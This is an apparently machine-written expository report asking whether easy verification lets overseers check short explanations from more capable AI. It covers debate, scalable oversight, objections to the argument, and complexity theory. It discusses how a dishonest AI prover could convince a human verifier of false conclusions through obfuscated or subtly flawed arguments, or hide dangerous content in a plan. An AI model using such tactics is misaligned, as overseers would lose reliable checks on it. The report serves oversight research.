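# Verification being easier than generation as grounds for short explanations

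## The argument from easy checking to short explanations

The slow way to factor 8,051 by hand is trial division, which means dividing by one prime after another. The first 22 primes fail before 83 divides exactly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051. The number theorist Carl Pomerance faced this problem in a school mathematics contest. In his account, which Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints, he spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem. One shortcut was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, a difference of two squares. If someone had given him the two factors, he could have skipped the search and confirmed them without trusting anybody.

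Solutions to many problems are easier to check than to find, and people who work on AI safety hope this will help with oversight. A system more capable than its supervisors may reach conclusions in mathematics, software or policy that the supervisors could not have reached, and they still have to decide whether to believe it. If checking is generally much easier than finding, they don't need to match the system's ability, only to follow the evidence it supplies. One might go further and conclude that the evidence can stay short however far ahead the system gets.

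### Inferential distance

This worry is older than current AI systems. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote about people who fail to explain things to one another. A clear argument has to start from what the audience already accepts and build from there. His example is a biologist who justifies evolution as the simplest explanation. That convinces a physicist, who knows the history that gives the phrase its force. To someone who doesn't know that history, it sounds like a mildly interesting remark, so the biologist has to argue for simplicity first.

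Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener accepts and the conclusion. The LessWrong entry *Inferential Distance* counts missing concepts as well as missing steps. Yudkowsky thought people habitually underestimate it, starting their explanations one step back when they need to go back two or more.

An AI system could be in the biologist's place. Anything the system has worked out that its overseer hasn't may need another step, so the distance could well grow with the gap in ability. At a minute a step, a hundred-step argument takes under two hours to read, and a million-step argument would take one reader about eight working years. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), who then led alignment research at OpenAI, started from the same mismatch, writing that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that systems can do but not of the tasks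 that people can reliably evaluate.

### Provers, verifiers and certificates

In complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, the prover is the party that asserts a conclusion and argues for it. Here the prover is usually an AI system. The verifier, or checker, is the weaker party, a person or a simple program, that decides whether to accept the conclusion. A certificate is evidence that lets the verifier confirm the conclusion without repeating the search that found it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is composite.

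A checking procedure needs two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true conclusion. Soundness means that a dishonest prover rarely gets the verifier to accept a false one. Both hold perfectly when a prover shows that a number is composite by giving two factors above 1. Every composite number has such a pair. The number 8,053 is prime, so the verifier will reject any pair offered for it after multiplying them. When the verifier makes random choices, textbooks usually require only that it accept true conclusions with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, since repeating the check pushes those probabilities towards 1 and 0.

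NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have certificates of reasonable size. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure *H* and a fixed polynomial *p* such that, for every question *q*,

the answer to *q* is "yes" ⇔ there is an *x* with |*x*| ≤ *p*(|*q*|) and *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1.

Here |*q*| is the length of the question, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can answer without being given *x*. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is strictly larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

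The definition of NP does not include the prover's power. The required length of the certificate *x* depends on the question and the checking procedure, so a prover a billion times faster does not need a longer certificate for the same question. This strengthens the hope for short explanations, because if the definition carried over to AI systems and their overseers, the required length of an explanation would not depend on the gap in power between them.

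### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Checking a conclusion is easier than finding it.
2. The conclusions that matter have certificates.
3. These certificates are short when written in steps that a person can judge.
4. The AI system can find them.
5. False conclusions do not get equally convincing ones.

So explanations stay short as the gap between the system and its overseers widens.

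Premise 1 gets most of the attention, but it establishes very little alone because it only concerns the ratio of checking work to finding work. If a conclusion takes a million years of human work to find and a thousandth of that to check, checking is far easier but still takes a thousand years. Premises 2 and 3 are needed to get from this ratio to the length of an explanation. They have to be separate because a certificate that is short for a program may be enormous for a person who needs every step spelled out.

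The argument needs premise 4 because the definition of NP guarantees only that a certificate exists. A system could arrive at a true belief by something like trained intuition and have no certificate to present.

Premise 5 is soundness with a human as the verifier. A comment under Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) uses invented numbers to show how it could fail. Suppose that among all possible texts of 10,000 bits, 2²⁰⁰ would look to a human reviewer like promising proposals for aligning AI, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Another commenter replied that the same count would imply that proposals written by people are almost never correct, which they thought only partly true. That seems a fair objection to the counting, since nobody draws proposals at random. But a proposal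 can still look right to a reviewer and be wrong, and the argument works only if looking right is a reliable sign of being right, even when a very capable system chooses what to show.

For a fixed question, the certificate needn't grow as the prover improves. But a more capable system will answer different questions, so the argument that explanations "stay" short also needs premises 2 and 3 to hold for those questions.

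### Who has relied on it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the most explicit use of the comparison with complexity theory. It proposes debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The paper compares tasks that people can perform themselves to P, and tasks they can only judge, such as a robot's backflip, to NP. If *H* is the human judge, answering a question *q* directly is *H*(*q*), and judging a proposed answer is ∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*), which means "there is an *x* that the judge accepts".

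They do not think this is enough. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, the claim that there is a flaw may itself be flawed, and so on, so they want a second system to argue back. Their proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is close to premise 5, except that an opponent helps the judge, and they say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

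People most often associate the slogan "verification is easier than generation" with Paul Christiano, the second of those three authors. Much of that association comes through a critic, Wentworth (2024), who reports in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano has sometimes summed up his view in those words. Wentworth rejects the view because, he argues, buyers routinely miss the flaws in ordinary goods. A commenter there suggested a narrower reading, that under many important conditions, verifying something is easier than generating something of the same complexity.

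In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano made a more guarded claim than the slogan. He distinguished tasks where a person can say which of two behaviours is better from tasks where the person can't. He gave drafting an infrastructure bill as an example of the second kind, since it would be "very, very hard" for him to tell which of two bills was better. For such tasks he was interested in a gradual process in which AI systems help people judge harder questions, and those judgements are used to train better systems. On this account, researchers partly have to develop ways to make checking easy.

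Leike states premise 1 most bluntly in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where "evaluation is easier than generation" is one of five reasons for optimism. He calls it a very general principle and says it also holds for alignment research. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he made the weaker claim that it holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about". In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes it as a common theme of scalable oversight, the family of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI.

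Leike's standard example is a language model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer will miss subtle bugs in it, but if a second model acts as a critic, pointing to a line and naming an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the reviewer can check the claim. In the 2023 talk, Leike added that sports spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and that smartphones are easier to choose than to build. He granted that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

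The bug report is a certificate that the program has a bug, but an overseer usually wants to establish that the program is safe to run. If the critic reports no bugs, that supports the program's safety only to the extent that the critic is thorough and honest. Leike acknowledged that the reviewer might not find all the problems this way.

He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, anyone with a good idea would struggle to explain it to others, and the field would have to wait for everybody to have the same idea independently. This is persuasive about colleagues, but they share most of their concepts, so it is weak evidence about an overseer and a system that don't.

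In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike split the claim in two. The strong version is that people on their own can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was unlikely. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was fairly optimistic about it. He added that refusing bad proposals matters much more than recognising every good one, because extra computation can make up for missing some good ones. In the terms above, he would give up some completeness to keep soundness. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts from the observation that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

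### What "short" measures

The phrase "a short explanation" can refer to three different quantities. Argument length is the number of steps in the full argument when the verifier can judge every step. Reading length is how much of the argument the verifier inspects before deciding. Production effort is the computation an honest prover needs to find and state the argument.

For 8,051, the first two are the same, a single multiplication, and the third is 23 trial divisions, or less work for someone who notices that it is a difference of two squares. The first two can also differ greatly. Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for twenty levels. The bottom level alone has 2²⁰ statements, a little over a million, but a verifier who follows one disputed branch from top to bottom meets only twenty subclaims, one per level. Irving and colleagues describe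 debate this way. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, but a single path through it is evidence about the rest if strong opponents choose the path.

Making an explanation shorter to read doesn't make it easier to produce, since an honest prover may have to know which of the million statements would survive a challenge. Irving and colleagues also worry that arguing well could take more model capacity than knowing the answer. If so, systems trained to debate would be weaker than their rivals, and developers would have a reason not to use them.

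An argument of any length can convince someone without helping them understand. The product 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is composite but doesn't show how anyone might have noticed this. Writing 8,051 as 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) comes much closer to an explanation, meaning an argument that lets a person see why a conclusion holds. The lecture slides *Quadratic Sieve* point out that this also works for other numbers, since *x* − *y* and *x* + *y* are the factors whenever *N* = *x*² − *y*².

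A judge can even be convinced by an argument while understanding almost none of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge with no category theory who hears that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can confirm that these claims imply the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. They expected the example to make readers uneasy, and it should, because the five premises support the existence of short certificates, while the conclusion is about explanations.

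The rest of the report challenges the premises roughly in order. Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on the kind of conclusion, and Wentworth's objection belongs to that discussion. Premise 3 is doubtful when the verifier lacks the prover's concepts, and interactive protocols address this by reducing how much the verifier reads without shortening the argument. Premises 4 and 5 are threatened by obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false conclusions with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Researchers have tried to defend both premises by studying arguments robust enough to check by sampling. Experiments with human checkers test premises 1 and 5. Machine-checked proofs test the last step, from a convincing certificate to an explanation that a person can follow.

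## Which conclusions have short certificates

### P, NP and what membership assumes

Two of the premises, that checking is easier than finding and that the conclusions that matter have certificates, have exact counterparts in the classes P and NP. P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which such an algorithm can confirm a "yes" answer when given a short certificate.

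Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. So in this setting checking is never harder than finding, ignoring polynomial differences in running time. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, then for some problems in NP no polynomial-time algorithm finds the answer.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a typical example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs to confirm that they are all friends.

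This problem is in NP because a list of names is a short certificate. Somebody had to notice that before the theory could be applied to the problem, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not have helped them notice it. Likewise, somebody would have to find a short certificate for "this policy will lower unemployment" or "this AI system is safe to deploy" before the theory could be applied to those claims. John Wentworth makes this complaint in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, where he argues that the belief in P ≠ NP supports only the claim that verifying is easier than generating among problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

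### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample concerns computer programs. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide whether a program halts for every program. For instance, a program can search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds one. It halts exactly when those axioms are inconsistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, their consistency cannot be proved from the axioms themselves unless they are inconsistent.

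Several commenters objected that the two tasks aren't comparable, because the generator writes one program of its own choosing while the verifier has to handle every program anyone could write. An overseer only has to check the program it receives, and can reject it.

In one thought experiment, a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile would satisfy anybody. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall", but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who wanted a program that halts, and received one that halts only if it finds a contradiction, can send it back.

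Another commenter pointed out that in complexity theory verifying means checking a proof, and that Wentworth's generator never supplied one. If the checker requires a proof that each program halts, and rejects any proof that is too hard to follow, then checking is easy by construction. Even a crude rule, "accept anything without loops or recursive calls", accepts the trivial programs in Wentworth's example. It rejects many programs that do halt, so it is incomplete, but it is still sound.

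Other commenters looked for better examples of easy generation and hard verification. One was the semiprime. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two primes, but someone who sees only the product has no known way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it. Whoever made it, though, can supply the factors. A generator with access to the reasons its answer is right usually has the material for a certificate. Without that access, premise 4, that the system can find the certificates, is doubtful.

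Wentworth replied that verification gets hard when the checker must be right for every possible input, which happens whenever somebody may be trying to fool the checker. A supplier who searches for submissions that look fine won't send the borderline cases that the checker knows to refuse. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. The commenter with the sand pile answered that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That is enough for an overseer who gets many attempts and can survive the misses, but much less reassuring for a single plan whose failure nobody can undo.

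The two of them agreed that verifying arbitrary software as secure is harder than writing secure software, but disagreed about how much this matters. Like Leike, the commenter relied on AI systems to find the security holes, and asked for an example of a hole that stays hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. The obvious place to look for one was the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The commenter had read some of the results and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once told about them.

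Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice such examples even if they were common. He also cited juries, which he called wildly unreliable even though each side's lawyer can point out the other's mistakes. Someone else observed that juries may misunderstand the legal criteria or ignore them. The commenter thought researchers could test the matter by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software an attacker can settle any dispute by breaking in. That seems right for software, but there is often no equivalent test for a research plan or an economic policy.

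### The refrigerator and the contractor's code

In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth listed everyday problems that he places outside NP, such as choosing a refrigerator. To put that choice in NP, he would need a Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates) that some input satisfies exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write that circuit, even if it could contain a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long run. An AI system's proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help him, because he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

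A commenter replied that this isn't a complexity-theory problem. Experts believe it is hard to verify a claimed count of the true/false assignments that satisfy a formula, but trying every assignment would eventually produce the count. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for finding the best refrigerator. The reply is correct, but premise 2 still fails, because a conclusion that nobody can state precisely has no certificate of any length.

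The buyer can instead ask whether a refrigerator fits a 60-centimetre gap and costs under £500, which is easy to check, and plenty of models will pass. Another commenter added that a purchaser has little time and only needs the purchase to make life better. This doesn't answer Wentworth's complaint, which was about flaws that buyers don't think to check for. Neither side had data. Wentworth expected that researching a random object in his house would turn up a flaw worth paying to remove, while the commenter said that a closer look at popular products had mostly revealed clever decisions.

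A biology paper on Wentworth's list is hard to verify for a different reason. He can check it for obvious statistical malpractice, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show that its main result is right. A better reader couldn't confirm the result from the paper either, because the missing evidence is in a laboratory.

The contractor case is closer to the software dispute. Wentworth outsources part of an app, receives a lot of C code, and wants to know whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle answer both questions, but he says expressing what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions anyway. A commenter agreed that writing code is often easier than validating someone else's, because a writer can stick to what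 they understand, while a validator has to deal with whatever code they are given.

Asking again helps a good deal with security, because the customer can insist on a restricted style and return anything that departs from it. A commenter on the halting post gave the example of websites, most of which refuse raw HTML from users because harmless HTML is hard to recognise. They accept a simpler format in which it is hard to write anything harmful. Asking again helps less with checking whether the code does what Wentworth wants, since readable code can still implement the wrong thing if the customer never worked out what the right thing was. It also can't help when a reviewer is confident and mistaken, because that reviewer won't ask again.

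### When the conclusion is that nothing exists

Sending work back also works only if a different answer would be acceptable. An overseer who wants a working program can accept any of thousands. But one who asks whether a cheaper plan exists, or whether a program already in use has a flaw, needs an answer to that specific question. If the answer is no, that is a claim about every possible plan or every possible input.

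Complexity theorists put many such claims in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is 8,053 prime?" belongs there because two smaller factors would prove that it isn't. But 8,053 is prime, which means that no such factors exist.

As it happens, this claim has a short certificate as well. Vaughan Pratt proved in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) that all primes do. For 8,053 the certificate is the number 2 together with the factorisation 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker divides certain powers of 2 by 8,053 and looks at the remainders:

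- 2⁸⁰⁵² leaves 1.
- 2⁴⁰²⁶, 2²⁶⁸⁴, 2⁷³² and 2¹³² leave 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694. Their exponents are 8,052 divided by each of its prime factors.

Because none of the last four remainders is 1, the powers of 2 leave every remainder from 1 to 8,052 before they repeat. Since 8,053 is odd, it shares no factor with any power of 2, and so none with any of these remainders. No number from 2 to 8,052 therefore divides 8,053. Trial division by 24 primes is about as quick at this size, but it soon becomes impractical for longer numbers. The certificate for a longer number must also include certificates for the larger prime factors, but its length still grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

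Number theory made this possible by turning a statement about all candidate factors into one about a few remainders. For many other universal claims, nobody knows such a trick. The standard case is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. One such assignment certifies a "yes", but the obvious evidence for a "no" is the full table of assignments, which has 2¹⁰⁰ rows (about 10³⁰) for a hundred variables.

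In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979), Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether any proof format could give every tautology a short proof. A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, so a formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when its negation is a tautology. They defined a proof system as a polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology and no proof of anything else. They showed that a system in which every tautology has a proof of polynomial length exists if and only if NP = coNP.

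If a proof system has a polynomial-size proof of every tautology, and its proofs can be checked in polynomial time, then those proofs are NP certificates for tautologies. Every problem in coNP translates into a question about tautologies, so all of coNP falls within NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have an NP checker, and that checker is itself such a proof system.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then whatever proof format an overseer chooses, some true claims of the form "no assignment works" have no polynomial-length proof in it, so even a more capable prover couldn't find one.

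Researchers have proved that some true claims have no short proof in particular formats. Armin Haken showed in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that resolution, a simple system that combines two clauses into a third, needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, the fact that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. The principle is easy to see by counting, and Cook had already found proofs of polynomial length in 1976 by letting resolution introduce new variables as abbreviations. A lower bound for one system may therefore depend more on the system's vocabulary than on the claim.

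"This code has no hole" has the same form, because a proof of it must cover every input. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that about 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of code, even though the designers had kept the program small so that they could verify it. It also assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct.

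For a plan proposed by an AI system, the comparable claim might be that it contains no hidden dangerous message. A commenter on the halting post called this "more co-NPish than NP-ish", because even when there is no such message, seeing the plan isn't enough to make that easy to verify.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

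The certificate for 7,824 is the colouring, which takes one bit per number, or 978 bytes. Checking it means confirming that each of the roughly 9,500 Pythagorean triples in that range contains both colours. A program does this almost instantly, and a person who spent a minute on each triple would finish in about four working weeks.

For 7,825, the claim is that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings fail. The three researchers translated it into a SAT formula, split that into about a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting proof took up almost 200 terabytes, some 200 billion times the size of the colouring for 7,824, even though the two questions are almost equally long and differ by a single number. At one 2,000-character page a minute, a person would need over 800,000 working years to read the proof.

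Nobody has shown that the proof must take 200 terabytes. That is the length of one proof in one format, and a mathematician may yet find an idea that shortens the proof for triples as Pratt's did for primes. The researchers also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which others can reconstruct the whole proof by recomputing the omitted parts. Publishing only the search program would be much shorter, but the checker would then have to repeat the search, which a certificate is meant to avoid. The case shows that a capable prover can settle a simple question without having a short certificate to offer, even though one may exist.

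### Best plans and winning positions

"This is the best plan" combines a claim that is easy to verify with one that is hard to verify. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of places, with 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. Anybody with the map data could check that it visited every place and add up its length. Proving that no route was shorter took other researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing time on one computer.

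They made most of the progress early. By June 2003 they had proved that every route is at least 855,528 units long, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01 per cent. That is close enough for most purposes, and Eurasia Review suggests that routing software should report any checkable bound of this kind alongside its plan. An overseer of a more capable system could ask for the same kind of bound. "Within one per cent of the best" may be far easier to certify than "the best", although for some problems even a rough bound is hard to prove, and the method only works when there is a quantity to measure.

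In games, the certificate for a forced win can grow exponentially with the length of the win. In chess, the certificate for a mate in one is just the move. A longer forced win needs a prepared answer to every reply the opponent might make. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, a certificate for a win that allows ten replies must cover 30¹⁰ lines of play, about 590 trillion, unless the prover finds a general argument that covers many of them together.

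Complexity theorists study chess on an *n* × *n* board because, on the ordinary board, one enormous table could in principle hold all the answers. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (1981) that, if no rule ends long games in a draw, deciding who wins is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P ≠ EXPTIME has been proved, unlike P ≠ NP, so generalised chess has no polynomial-time algorithm. Whether winning positions have short certificates is still open, but almost nobody expects them to.

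For some harder problems, we can show without any unproven conjecture that short certificates don't always exist. NEXP is defined like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time. Researchers proved in the 1970s that NEXP is strictly larger than NP. One of its hardest problems takes a compact circuit that describes an exponentially large network and asks whether the network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A colouring proves that it can, but may be exponentially longer than the circuit, and no other format provides short certificates for every "yes". Premise 2 is therefore false if it is meant to cover all well-defined conclusions.

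If a program halts, a record of its run certifies this, but no computable function of the program's length limits the record's length. A checker who questions the prover instead of reading a fixed text can verify answers to problems beyond NP, but not to the halting problem without further help.

### What remains unproven

P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP are both open. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, because swapping "yes" and "no" answers leaves P unchanged, so P = NP would make NP and coNP equal. If finding solutions turned out to be as easy as checking them, then, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, which is odd for an argument that infers short explanations from checking being easier.

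In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables, and states that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with *n* variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

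2^(O(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))) steps,

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, which is what it takes to refute ETH.

By early December the claim had strong support but no completed independent review. OpenAI had published a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each deduction. The complexity theorist Ryan O'Donnell and the computer scientist Shiva Kintali had written simpler versions. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of ETH, were helping to organise the review, and Eurasia Review reports that their discussion forum warned readers not to treat participation as certification. Eurasia Review also mentions a 25 November preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass with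 another argument against ETH. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) still described the AI-discovered results as under review.

Impagliazzo told AFP that he would much have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thought process (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). A Lean proof is a certificate, but it doesn't provide the explanation he wanted.

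Even a fully confirmed refutation would leave P versus NP open, since P = NP requires a polynomial algorithm and this one is far slower. If logarithms are taken to base 2 and the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, the exponent at *n* = 65,536 is exactly *n*, which is no improvement on trying all 2ⁿ assignments. It falls to half of *n* only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The true constant may be different, but the saving grows very slowly. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical SAT solvers already use.

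The speed-up also does not carry over to the rest of NP. A travelling-salesman problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has many more variables than the original has cities, which cancels the gain. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for the travelling-salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, and that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a much faster method for 3-SAT.

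The consequences for certificates are small. A checker could confirm that a 3-SAT formula has no solution by running the new algorithm instead of reading a proof, and for large enough n this would be faster than any check taking 2ᶜⁿ steps. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm has no bearing on whether NP = coNP.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The conjecture compares the determinant of a square matrix, which is *ad* − *bc* in the two-by-two case, with the permanent, which has only plus signs (*ad* + *bc*). Determinants are easy to compute. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the new proof shows any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix needs more than polynomially many operations. Lean accepted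 the proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that no human mathematician had checked it.

This result doesn't settle P versus NP either, because ordinary algorithms can do things that such circuits may be unable to imitate. Fortnow illustrates the gap with two similar-looking questions. Random inputs make it easy to test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, but deciding whether a simple circuit of logic gates can ever output "true" is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. He expects that neither people nor machines will settle P versus NP.

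Settling whether P equals NP might change less than one would think. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still do well on the problems people care about. Fortnow also observes that a fast algorithm for every problem in NP would let any computer find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

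## How an argument lengthens when the checker lacks the prover's concepts

The length of a theorem's shortest formal proof depends on the formal system, which is the language, axioms and rules of inference that the checker accepts. According to Premise 3, certificates are short when measured in steps a person can judge, so whether the premise is true depends on the person as well as the conclusion. Some true claims may have no short proof in any system, because NP and coNP probably differ, while others have a short proof that a particular checker can't use.

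### Counting people and houses

If a speaker has 15 handouts for 20 people, some will have to share. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, reports that non-mathematicians find inferences like this obvious. This is an instance of the pigeonhole principle, Haken's example of a claim with no short proof in resolution. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, the simplest resolution proof for *n* holes takes about 2ⁿ steps, multiplied by a polynomial, and no resolution proof is much shorter.

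Resolution is weak here because each line must be a list of alternatives, such as "Ann is not in house 3, or Bob is not in house 3". No short line of this kind can express that at most forty people live in the first forty houses. Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems for propositional logic, allow any combination of "and", "or" and "not" as a line. In 1987 Samuel Buss used this freedom to write formulas for counting, and obtained polynomial-length proofs, as *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) recounts.

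Some systems lie between these two. If each line may nest only *d* layers of "and" and "or", a bound by Johan Håstad, which *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) quotes, puts the shortest proof at

exp(Ω(*n*^(1/(4*d* − 2))))

or more, where Ω leaves out a constant factor. The power of *n* is 1/6 for two layers and 1/10 for three. So the guaranteed minimum length falls as the language gets richer, although it stays above every polynomial for any fixed *d*.

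Ketland gives a larger example, in which 100 people live in 99 houses, so at least two people must share a house. He estimates that a first-order derivation of this without numbers or sets would probably need more than 10⁸ symbols, or 50,000 pages of 2,000 characters. If the checker accepts numbers and functions, the proof takes a few lines. There are more people than houses, so no function from people to houses can give each person a different house.

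### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a statement that a prover proves once and can then reuse. Suppose that a property *D* holds of 1, and that whenever it holds of *x*, it holds of *x* + 1. To show directly that *D* holds of 1,048,577, a prover applies the second fact 1,048,576 (2²⁰) times.

The same proof is short with lemmas. Let lemma *k* state that whenever *D* holds of *x*, it holds of *x* + 2ᵏ. Lemma 0 is the fact we started with, and each later lemma follows from applying the previous one twice. Proving lemmas 1 through 20 therefore takes forty applications, and the prover finishes by applying lemma 20 once to the number 1.

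Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that any first-order proof with lemmas can be rewritten without them. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov constructed sequences of theorems whose proofs grow slowly when lemmas are available. Without lemmas, the number of steps needed to prove the *n*th theorem grows like a tower of *n* twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

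Short proofs of the pigeonhole principle seem to depend on lemmas, abbreviations or a rule for substituting formulas. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) reported that every polynomial-size proof known until then used at least one of these.

Missing lemmas are the easiest gap for a prover to fill, because the checker doesn't have to take anything on trust. The prover proves the lemma once, and the checker remembers it. The argument gets much longer when the checker insists on seeing the proof again each time the lemma is used.

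### Axioms that the checker does not accept

The gap can also lie in the axioms. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a logic of the next higher order makes it possible "to shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available", in the translation that Ketland quotes. First-order arithmetic speaks about all numbers, second-order arithmetic also about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about all sets of those sets, and so on. Pick any computable function *g*, however fast it grows. There are infinitely many theorems of the lower system for which

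*k* > *g*(*l*),

where *k* is the length of the shortest proof in that system and *l* is the length of the shortest proof one level up. Gödel didn't publish a proof. Buss gave the first publicly known one in 1994, according to his abstract on PhilArchive.

A sentence that refers to itself shows how a stronger axiom can shorten a proof this much. Let *S* be the sentence "*S* has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

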